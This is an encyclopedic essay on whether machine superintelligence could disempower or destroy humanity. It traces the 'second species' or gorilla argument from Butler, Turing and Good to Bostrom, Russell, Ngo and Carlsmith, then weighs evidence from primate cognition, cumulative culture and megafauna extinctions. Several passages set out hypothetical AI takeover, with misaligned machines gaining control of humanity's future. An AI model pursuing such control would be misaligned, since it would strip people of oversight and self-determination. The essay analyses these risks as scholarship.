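# Existential risk from the transition to machine intelligence

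## The argument and its history

Humans decide what happens to most other large animals. The survival of gorillas, for example, depends far more on what people do than on what gorillas do. The usual explanation is cognitive ability. Humans are weaker than gorillas but far better at planning, inventing and working together. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans.

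Existential risk from the transition to machine intelligence is the possibility that this transition would end humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. People have argued for and against this possibility for more than 150 years, often drawing quite different conclusions from the same comparison between species.

### What the terms mean

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many fields, whatever mechanism produces it. The breadth matters because a machine can beat every human at one task without dominating anyone, as a calculator does at sums, an example the research group AI Impacts gives in its *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). The definition does not require consciousness. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013) acknowledge that some people doubt a machine could ever be conscious,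 but answer that a machine without consciousness could still become vastly better than humans at steering the future towards its goals. A goal in this sense is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about, whether or not it feels any desire for it.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled at physics but had poor social skills would not qualify. The paper leaves open what the system runs on (a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue) and whether it has experiences.

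Existential catastrophe is harder to define. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry keeps this wording. Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, defined existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

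Both definitions cover more than extinction, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why they have to. A nuclear war could leave survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Humans would still exist in both cases, but most of what their future might have held would be gone. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) sorts the possibilities into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity could go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it, reach it in an irreparably flawed way, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

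All four are permanent, and a thought experiment that Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why that matters so much. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing.

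A working definition of existential catastrophe, close to Bostrom's and Ord's, is human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Greaves likewise holds that if another kind of being, such as artificial intelligence, replaced humans, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. So whether machines are conscious may greatly affect how bad it would be if they took control, though it has no bearing on whether they could.

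Disempowerment is the outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Gorillas are in roughly this position now. Disempowerment and existential catastrophe overlap, but they are not the same by definition, because people could in principle live well under rulers they could not remove.

### From Butler to Carlsmith

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist. The letter applied the theory of evolution to machinery, treating machines as a new kingdom of life in which human use plays the role of natural selection. Butler compared the shrinking of clocks into watches to the way large early vertebrates gave way to smaller descendants, and he called the knob under a tobacco pipe a rudimentary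 organ. The letter is partly a joke, but Butler also asked what would succeed humans as the dominant creature on Earth. He answered that humans were building their own successors by giving machines a self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect had done for humanity.

Butler expected machines to domesticate humans. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. Butler states that this dependence, and so the reassurance it offers, would last only until machines could reproduce on their own. Yet in the same letter he then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, adding that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

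Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the theme in 1951 and pointed to *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of Butler's letter. In a passage that Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote, he wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the reasoning he sees behind this prediction. Human power over the world comes from intelligence, so machines with more intelligence would have more power, and it is hard to see how humans could keep power over them forever. As Russell reads it, Turing's argument does not rely on mutual need, unlike Butler's earlier comparison with horses and dogs.

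In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also wrote that it would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

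Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that proviso was too easy. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can simulate the world in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would follow. He named extinction as one possibility, and for the others he told readers to think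 of the different ways humans relate to animals.

In the 2010s, writers settled on the great apes for the comparison. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote that humans might be unable to negotiate with a superintelligence, just as chimpanzees are in no position to negotiate with humans. In 2015 Bostrom used the apes to argue against the idea that people could simply turn off a dangerous machine. In a passage collected by AI Impacts, he said that chimpanzees had reasons to switch humanity off but failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. Russell named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. The problem, as a Cato Institute review quotes it, is whether humans can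 "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell spends much of the book trying to show that they can.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most careful version. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument, because it ends with humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at least as capable as humans at most intellectual tasks.) Dissatisfied with earlier statements of the case, Ngo broke it into four premises:

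- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, meaning that they aim at outcomes humans do not want and trade off against what humans do want.
- The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo does not predict that the whole argument will come true, only that it has a significant chance of doing so "without a concerted effort to prevent it". In the report's conclusion he puts most confidence in the premise that people will build superintelligent AIs, then in the one about control, then in misalignment, and least in the premise that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals, each judged on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Older versions of the argument mostly left out the two premises about goals.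 Ngo adds them because, he argues, humans succeeded not through intelligence alone but also through a relentless drive to survive and thrive. Anyone who uses human history to predict what AIs will do therefore has to ask what would motivate the AIs, and Ngo concedes that his own answers may treat them too much like people.

In the first essay of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to two lines. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and objects to a related comparison, with aliens on their way to Earth, on the grounds that humans get to build these aliens. He still uses the species argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, because he thinks the intuition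 is tracking something. He also has reservations about its tone, since a story of conflict between species leaves out curiosity, care and fellow-feeling, which are other ways of meeting a new kind of mind.

### How to test an argument from analogy

Carlsmith's caution fits the general reputation of arguments by analogy. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha's 2010 book on analogy, Easwaran writes that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. Easwaran adds that people typically use them in domains they do not yet understand well enough for anything more definitive, and the future of AI is one of those domains.

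An argument from analogy starts with a familiar case that resembles an unfamiliar one in certain known respects. The familiar case has some further feature, so the unfamiliar case plausibly has it too. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might well be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. The resemblances were real, but Reid could not show which of them, if any, accounted for life on Earth. John Stuart Mill seems to have dismissed the argument because people knew so little about what else might be relevant.

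In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set stricter conditions for arguments from analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities. In the familiar case, the shared features must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the unfamiliar case. The two cases must also not be known to differ in anything essential. Physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed by Hesse's standard, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

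Bartha reduces the test to two conditions. First, in the familiar case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument projects onto the new case. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two cases. A difference is critical if it would break that connection.

An analogy that passes Hesse's test or Bartha's shows only that its conclusion deserves investigation. Showing that the conclusion is true requires evidence that the causal link in the first case also holds in the second. Benjamin Franklin understood this in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, inferred that pointed metal would also attract lightning, and added, "Let the experiment be made." With superintelligence, the full experiment is what people are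 worried about, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

The species argument is an analogy between humans' relation to other animals and machines' relation to humans, both of which involve a wide gap in cognitive ability. On this argument, greater ability gives humans control over the fate of other animals and would give machines control over the fate of humans. Two differences between the cases might break the link between ability and control. First, humans will design the machines and, as Bostrom puts it, "get to make the first move", whereas gorillas did not design humans. Second, evolution gave humans the drive that Ngo describes, which a machine may or may not have.

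### The six steps

Written out in full, the argument from human dominance to existential catastrophe makes six claims:

1. Greater cognitive ability gave humans their dominance over other species.
2. Machines can exceed human cognitive ability.
3. They may do so quickly.
4. Greater ability would give machines power over humans.
5. Machines would use that power against human interests.
6. The result would be permanent, and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

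The gorilla analogy most directly supports the claim that ability would give machines power. That support depends on the claim about human dominance, which is a question for biology, anthropology and history. If that claim is wrong, machines might still gain power for other reasons, but the analogy would no longer be evidence that they will.

The comparison with gorillas shows at most that ape-level ability was not the upper limit of intelligence. It does not show that a machine can outthink a person, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom have to go beyond it to argue that the human level is not the limit either. The comparison only partly supports the claim that the transition would be fast. Vinge drew on the rise of humankind to argue for rapid change, but Good's argument rests on machines designing machines, which has no counterpart among apes. Speed is also the only claim the conclusion does not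 need, since a slow transition could end in the same place. It mainly affects how long people would have to notice and respond.

The comparison with how humans treat other animals gives mixed evidence about whether machines would act against human interests. People have harmed gorillas mostly while pursuing other aims, which suggests that harm does not require hatred. Butler, however, expected machines to treat humans kindly, based on how people treat horses and dogs. Which precedent fits, if either does, depends on what goals the machines have and whether they still need humans. Only an argument about machines can settle that. AI Impacts sets out a version of the argument that omits this step and goes directly from superior ability to humans losing control and the future losing most of its value.

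That loss of value also needs its own defence. Among other species, dominance by one has sometimes driven a weaker one extinct and sometimes left it alive but dependent. We cannot infer from these cases that human dependence would last forever, or how much of humanity's potential would be lost if it did. How much would be lost depends partly on what one thinks makes a future worth having.

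## Why humans came to dominate other species

The argument's first claim is that humans came to dominate other species because of their greater cognitive ability. Few people would dispute this as stated, but "cognitive ability" can mean either what one human brain can do by itself or what people can do after learning from earlier generations. The second depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that build up over time beyond what one individual could invent.

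How well human dominance predicts what machines could do depends on whether better brains or culture explains it. If better brains do, a single machine with a better "brain" is a close parallel. If culture does, a single machine may be no parallel at all, and the right comparison is with a population of machines that learn from one another.

### Better brains

*The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) reports that the human brain is three to four times the size of great apes' brains. Size alone cannot explain human abilities, because an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. Brain size relative to body size is not a reliable guide either, because capuchin monkeys rank above great apes on that measure but behave less flexibly.

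Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted neurons instead, assuming that neurons are the brain's basic units for processing information. They examined one adult male African elephant and found 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely associated with reasoning and planning, had only 5.6 billion neurons, while the human cortex has about 16.3 billion in half the mass. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons in the elephant's cerebellum process signals from the trunk and from calls too low for humans to hear.

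The elephant's larger total does not refute the idea that humans have better brains, but it weakens the evidence. The same research group had earlier proposed that cognitive ability correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and elephants have three times as many of these as humans. Humans have more neurons in the cortex alone, but picking the measure that gives the expected ranking is weaker evidence than predicting the ranking in advance.

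Humans also appear to have only 1.4 to 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Pittella cites a count of 7.4 billion in one female chimpanzee, while studies of humans have produced averages between 10.2 and 21 billion, depending on the method and the people sampled. In the study with the lowest average, one person had only 7.2 billion, slightly fewer than the chimpanzee. The comparison is rough because counting methods differ and the chimpanzee figure comes from a single animal, but a factor of about two in neurons seems unlikely to explain by itself how humans came to build cities and satellites.

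The way the brain is wired may matter more than how many neurons it has. Pittella describes the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain regions for producing and understanding speech. It is well developed in humans and much reduced in chimpanzees. But if wiring for language is the important difference, the brain-based explanation of human dominance overlaps with the cultural one, because people pass on much of what they know through language.

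The human population grew from about 2 million around 70,000 years ago to about 8 billion now, according to Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science and mathematics as people do today, but had neither because nobody could teach them. If Vinding is right, better brains cannot explain the population growth, because people already had them when it began.

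### Children compared with apes

One way to separate the effects of brains and culture is to test humans who have absorbed little culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children (numbers from Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*). The children were about two and a half, too young for reading or school. The physical tasks tested how well participants understood space, quantity and cause. The social tasks tested whether they could imitate a solution, communicate without words and work out what someone intended.

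Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did more than twice as well as the apes on the social tasks. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit, scratched and hit the tube, mostly without success.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes. Their "cultural intelligence hypothesis" is that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that most other human abilities follow from those skills. The psychologist David Premack objected in Scientific American that each animal ability serves one narrow goal, whereas people can apply theirs to many. Apes and children could score equally on a fixed set of tasks despite this difference. The experimenters were also human, so the apes, unlike the children,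 had to learn from another species.

The result also depends on age. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, children and apes did equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes had stayed at the level of two-year-olds. On social tasks, the children led at two and had increased their lead by four. The 2007 study therefore does not show that adult humans reason about the physical world no better than apes do.

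But the later lead does not show that brains matter more than culture, because a four-year-old has had two more years of conversation and instruction than a two-year-old. Wobber and colleagues tested the idea that early social skills speed up the rest of a child's mental development, and their results fit it. The results would fit equally well if the human brain simply matured into a better general reasoner.

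In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave a version of the same test to three species of lemur, whose brains are far smaller than those of apes (1.6 cubic centimetres for a mouse lemur, about 368 for a chimpanzee). The lemurs did worse than apes and monkeys on physical tasks but about as well on social ones, which seems to count against any close link between brain size and social ability. But the comparison left out two tasks: learning a technique from a demonstrator, which no lemur managed, and using a tool, which only one did. The lemurs therefore matched apes at skills such as judging what an experimenter intended, but not at learning techniques, the skill that culture needs most.

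In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens on tasks adapted for an animal that uses its beak. From the age of four months, the ravens performed much like adult apes on quantity, causality and social tasks, including social learning. Ravens lack the layered cortex of mammals, although songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. An animal evidently does not need an ape's brain to match apes on these tasks. But neither ravens nor apes have anything close to human technology, so the tests may largely miss whatever made the difference for humans.

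### How knowledge lasts long enough to grow

Many animals learn from one another, but their traditions mostly stay simple. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has argued that only humans copy accurately enough for improvements to accumulate, as a ratchet stops a wheel from slipping back. In his account, this accumulation depends mainly on transmission fidelity, the chance that a skill passes correctly from one individual to the next.

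Some simple arithmetic shows why small differences in fidelity could matter so much. Suppose one person teaches a skill to one learner, who later teaches one more, and so on, and each copy succeeds with probability *p*. The first attempt at transmission certainly happens. The second happens only if the first succeeded, so its probability is *p*. The third has probability *p*², and so on. The average number of transmissions, counting the one that finally fails, is

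1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

| Chance that each copy succeeds | Average number of transmissions | Chance that the skill survives ten transmissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% |

Halving the rate at which people fail to pass on a skill doubles how long the skill lasts. Raising the success rate from 0.90 to 0.99 makes it last ten times as long, which gives people far more chances to improve it or combine it with something else.

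In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) used a computer simulation to test whether longer-lasting skills would lead to cumulative culture. Each simulated group began with two simple cultural traits, such as basic techniques. At every step, the group invented a new basic trait, combined two existing traits, modified one or lost one. They ran each group for 5,000 steps and varied how often each event happened. They used the rate of loss to represent how accurately traits were copied, since poorly copied traits disappear sooner.

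The rate of loss alone explained 75% of the variation in how rich and complex a group's culture became. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only if losses made up no more than half of all events, and it became much richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%.

That threshold is not very surprising, because every event in the main version of the simulation is either a gain or a loss, so a group with a loss rate above 50% loses traits faster than it gains them. A second version without this constraint is better evidence that loss matters, since loss was still the most important factor. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that nobody had measured the typical fidelity of social learning in different species. The simulation shows only that better copying could have produced human culture.

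Real learners also have more than one teacher, and *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) shows that this can preserve a skill even when copying is unreliable. If everyone learns from one randomly chosen person, and copying succeeds with probability *p* < 1, the share of people with the skill is multiplied by *p* each generation until the skill disappears. If everyone instead tries to learn from *n* different people, the share is multiplied by about *np* per generation while the skill is rare, so the skill spreads whenever *np* is greater than 1. With two teachers, *p* must be above 0.5. With ten, a *p* of only 0.23 is enough to keep the skill in 90% of the population.

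Enquist and colleagues consider a fidelity as high as 0.9 rare even among humans. If so, human knowledge has survived largely because many people hold it at once, and group size matters as well as each learner's skill. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that larger and better-connected populations build up know-how faster. He cites studies comparing traditional tools across islands in Polynesia and Oceania with populations of different sizes.

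Laboratory experiments support both points. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers made and passed on things like paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements accumulated more readily when people could teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. Some chains improved their products just by copying the successful versions, even though nobody correctly understood why the changes worked. A society can therefore become much more capable without any of its members becoming cleverer.

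Brains and culture probably also shaped each other. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, accurate cultural transmission led to larger brains. When social learning was already widespread, large brains evolved under many conditions once transmission fidelity passed 0.85, but fidelity had to be close to perfect if individuals began by learning mostly on their own. This may help explain why so few species, and perhaps only one lineage, evolved large brains this way.

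### What other animals' cultures lack

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not work out alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a puzzle box. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab to reach sugar solution. The first push brought no reward, which made the sequence very hard to discover. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony for 24 days, but no bee opened one.

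The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators. Training took about two days per bee and worked only with a temporary reward under the blue tab. Each of 15 untrained bees foraged alongside a demonstrator, and five learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the first step.

An animal therefore does not need a human brain, or even a large one, to learn from others what it could not invent alone. But humans designed the box and helped the first bees through the difficult step, so the experiment does not show whether bees ever build up such knowledge in the wild.

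In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compare human culture with animal cultures and with other ways in which parents pass characteristics to their offspring. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. Morgan gives examples in *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News). A young leafcutter ant queen takes some of her mother's fungus with her to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from wild fungus. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex.

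On this view, human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning it can keep accumulating while other systems reach limits and stop. Morgan suspects that animals are limited by how they think about what they are doing. Making breakfast, for example, involves subgoals such as collecting the pots or cooking the food, each with its own steps in the right order. People can build and remember very long sequences of this kind. Other animals may be unable to, which would restrict what their cultures could contain.

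Lewis and Laland assumed in their simulation that a group could modify any trait and combine almost any two, so the simulated groups already had something close to open-endedness, and fidelity determined how far they got. Accurate copying may well be necessary for a culture like ours, but a species that copied perfectly and could not combine what it learned would keep the same few skills indefinitely.

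Open-endedness also makes the individual brain part of the explanation again, because holding a long plan in mind is something each person does alone. If Morgan and Feldman are right, humans needed this ability before their culture could grow without limit, and then needed many generations of culture before the ability gave them much power.

### When culture began to accumulate

Stone tools are the best evidence for when cumulative culture began. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make tools from the past 3.3 million years, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). For comparison, they used tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking. These tools, which represent what is possible without cumulative culture, took between one and six steps to make.

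Until about 1.8 million years ago, the tools of early human relatives fell within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago, their tools took 4 to 7 steps to make, at or slightly above the range. After that, they took 5 to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture had begun by around 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

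Other evidence is roughly consistent with this. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed what kind of teaching people would have needed to pass on 103 cultural traits from the Paleolithic, the period of early stone tools. They conclude that people could explain things to each other openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago. They place the crucial period for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Lewis and Laland, however, note that many archaeologists think *Homo erectus* already benefited strongly from accumulated knowledge about 1.8 million years ago, because its hand axes took considerable skill to make.

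Toolmaking is far older than any of these dates for complex culture. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early stone tool tradition, and found no gap long enough to suggest that people ever lost the skill. If people passed it on without a break, knowledge survived for a very long time while hardly growing, which fits the view that retention is not enough. But the tools were simple enough that different groups could have reinvented them.

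Brains had also grown a great deal before the jump in complexity. Pittella gives a skull capacity of 413 cubic centimetres for the early human relative *Australopithecus afarensis*, between 900 and 1,041 for *Homo erectus* and 1,350 for modern humans. This order of events suggests that larger brains made cumulative culture possible but did not produce it straight away.

### One machine or a society of machines

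If people owe their power to accumulated knowledge and cooperation, it is much less clear that one very clever machine could do to humanity what humanity did to gorillas. Vinding makes this objection, arguing that two changes separate modern humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language, which made science possible, and technology that each generation improves. Both were steps from nothing to something, so a machine could not repeat them. It could improve on human physics, for example, but could not make the leap from no physics to some. Vinding also thinks that both changes came more from the exchange of information between brains than from changes inside any one brain. If so, improving a single machine's "brain" would have much less effect than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

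Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly argues that human dominance does not come from individual intelligence alone, so superhuman AI systems might not outcompete people. Grace also points out that large organisations such as corporations are already powerful systems that do things "vastly beyond the ability of individual humans". These organisations seek power and their goals differ from humanity's, yet people have mostly contained the resulting problems.

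The comparison with organisations is useful but limited. A corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or report a crime, and who think only at human speed. An organisation of machines might not have these limits.

Vinding's point about unrepeatable steps seems right, but dominance may not require a step of that kind. He puts the best possible chess program at a rating of about 3,600, some 700 points above the highest rating any human has achieved, and describes this gap as small compared with the range of human ability. Yet by his own calculation, a player 700 points behind would score only about 1.5% against the stronger one, even though both fully understand the rules. Chess is a narrow contest and proves nothing about control of the world, but it does show that a difference of degree can be decisive.

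Machines could work together and build on existing knowledge. A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers that a computer can copy without error, so its skills can be passed on with effectively no loss. When a human expert dies, someone else needs years to acquire the same skill, whereas every new copy of a model has the model's skills from the start. The number of copies that can run is limited mainly by available computing power.

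Machines can also share what they learn more directly than people can. Developers can train one model on records of what many copies did, or update all the copies together. People have to put their knowledge into words or demonstrations, from which the learner has to reconstruct it. A group of machines could therefore have both the large population and the accurate transmission of knowledge that seem to have mattered for humans.

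Language models start from human culture, because developers train them on text written by very large numbers of people. NEXT Conference's *Rethinking intelligence* (2025) argues that such models therefore inherit a collective intelligence and have far greater breadth than any single person. If that is right, a machine does not need to develop science from scratch, because it begins with the science people already have.

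Each part of this reply has weaknesses. Perfect copies share the same mistakes, and Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that precise imitation can be fragile when conditions change, and that combining copying with trial and error may be more robust. Duplicating a file also preserves knowledge without adding to it. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* warns that models trained on the output of other models may amplify errors instead of correcting them. This is a real risk where nothing checks the output, but it is less serious in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a proof or a test can show whether an answer is right.

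The same article maintains that AI contributes nothing to the cultural processes behind human intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with what AI already does. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* describes generative AI as becoming an active "agent" in producing culture, through artistic and technological inventions. The institute expects future progress to depend on competition between groups that combine people and machines, which differs from one species replacing another.

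The implications for machines depend on which explanation is right. If humans came to dominate mainly because of their individual brains, the worrying system is a single machine that reasons better than people. The modest difference in neurons between humans and chimpanzees would then be a reason for concern, since a small improvement would have had enormous effects. If accumulated knowledge was the main cause, the cleverness of any one machine is less worrying than how many machines there are, how freely they exchange what they learn and how much they can build on it. If open-endedness was the main cause, machines could surpass humans only by going further or faster along a path that people can also follow.

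The cultural explanation also implies that people facing intelligent machines would have an advantage that gorillas lacked when facing humans. Gorillas never had access to human knowledge, whereas people would already have everything the machines had learned from them and could use what the machines went on to discover. People would lose this advantage only if machines accumulated knowledge that people could not understand or never got to see.

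## What human dominance did to other species

Human dominance had large effects on other animals long before anyone farmed or built a city. For the species argument, the effects of human dominance are the closest thing to data on what happens when one kind of being becomes far more capable than the rest. People drove some species extinct, bred others in enormous numbers, and nearly destroyed a few before protecting them.

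### The loss of the largest mammals

More than 178 species of mammal heavier than 44 kilograms died out between about 52,000 and 9,000 BCE, according to Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022). The losses included mammoths, sabre-toothed cats and giant ground sloths. The world had only around 5 million people at the end of that period.

Large mammals died out at a much higher rate than small ones. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Eleven survived: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two species of wild cattle. Very few species of mammal under 10 kilograms disappeared.

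The extinctions happened at different times in different places, mostly around or after the arrival of modern humans. Our World in Data compiled the figures below, which are for genera (groups of closely related species). All the dates are rough.

| Region | Large-mammal genera lost | Humans arrived (years ago) | Main extinctions (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 88% | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–32,000 |
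| Eurasia | 35% | 48,000–40,000 | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 |
| North America | 72% | 20,000–12,000 | 15,600–11,500 |
| South America | 83% | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 |

Extinctions on islands mostly came later, about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Africa, where humans evolved, lost only 21% of its genera. One common explanation is that African animals had time to adapt as human hunters slowly improved, whereas animals elsewhere first met humans who were already skilled hunters. Svenning and colleagues consider this plausible but say it is unclear what the adaptation would have been.

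### Humans or climate

People reached the Americas at roughly the time the last ice age was ending, so the dates alone cannot separate the effects of humans and climate. Researchers still disagree about which was the main cause of the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 blamed mainly humans, 82 mainly climate and 71 a mixture, while about a third named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favoured humans over climate by 36% to 17%, while those in journals on the geology and climate of the period favoured climate by 31% to 15%.

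These counts measure opinion, and they give a paper about one Arctic species the same weight as a worldwide analysis. The worldwide analyses overwhelmingly favour humans as the cause, as do nearly all the studies of islands.

The main difficulty for the climate explanation is that the large animals had survived many ice ages in the previous million years. Elephants and their relatives had lived through severe swings in climate for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, and disappeared from both only about 10,000 years ago. Svenning and colleagues also point out that earlier changes in climate killed plants and molluscs and did not disproportionately affect big mammals.

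Genetics offers a separate test, because a genome contains traces of how large the breeding population was in the past. Two copies of a gene tend to share a more recent ancestor when the population is small. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) used these traces to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 living species of large mammals. They fitted a model relating each species' numbers to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good until about 75,000 years ago and became steadily worse after that, because the model did not predict the collapse of real populations. Of the 32 models the team compared across the whole period, the best used only the arrival of humans. They estimate that the total number and weight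 of large wild animals fell by 92–95% in 50,000 years.

Average temperature and rainfall are a crude summary of climate. Svenning also co-wrote both the review and the genetic study, so the two are not fully independent. A different group, Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), reached a more mixed conclusion in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*. They simulated about 2,000 mammal species and found that the harsh climate at the peak of the last ice age created the conditions for the decline, while the spread of humans was crucial to the final extinction of mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths. The human share of the decline in such a simulation depends partly on how it represents hunting.

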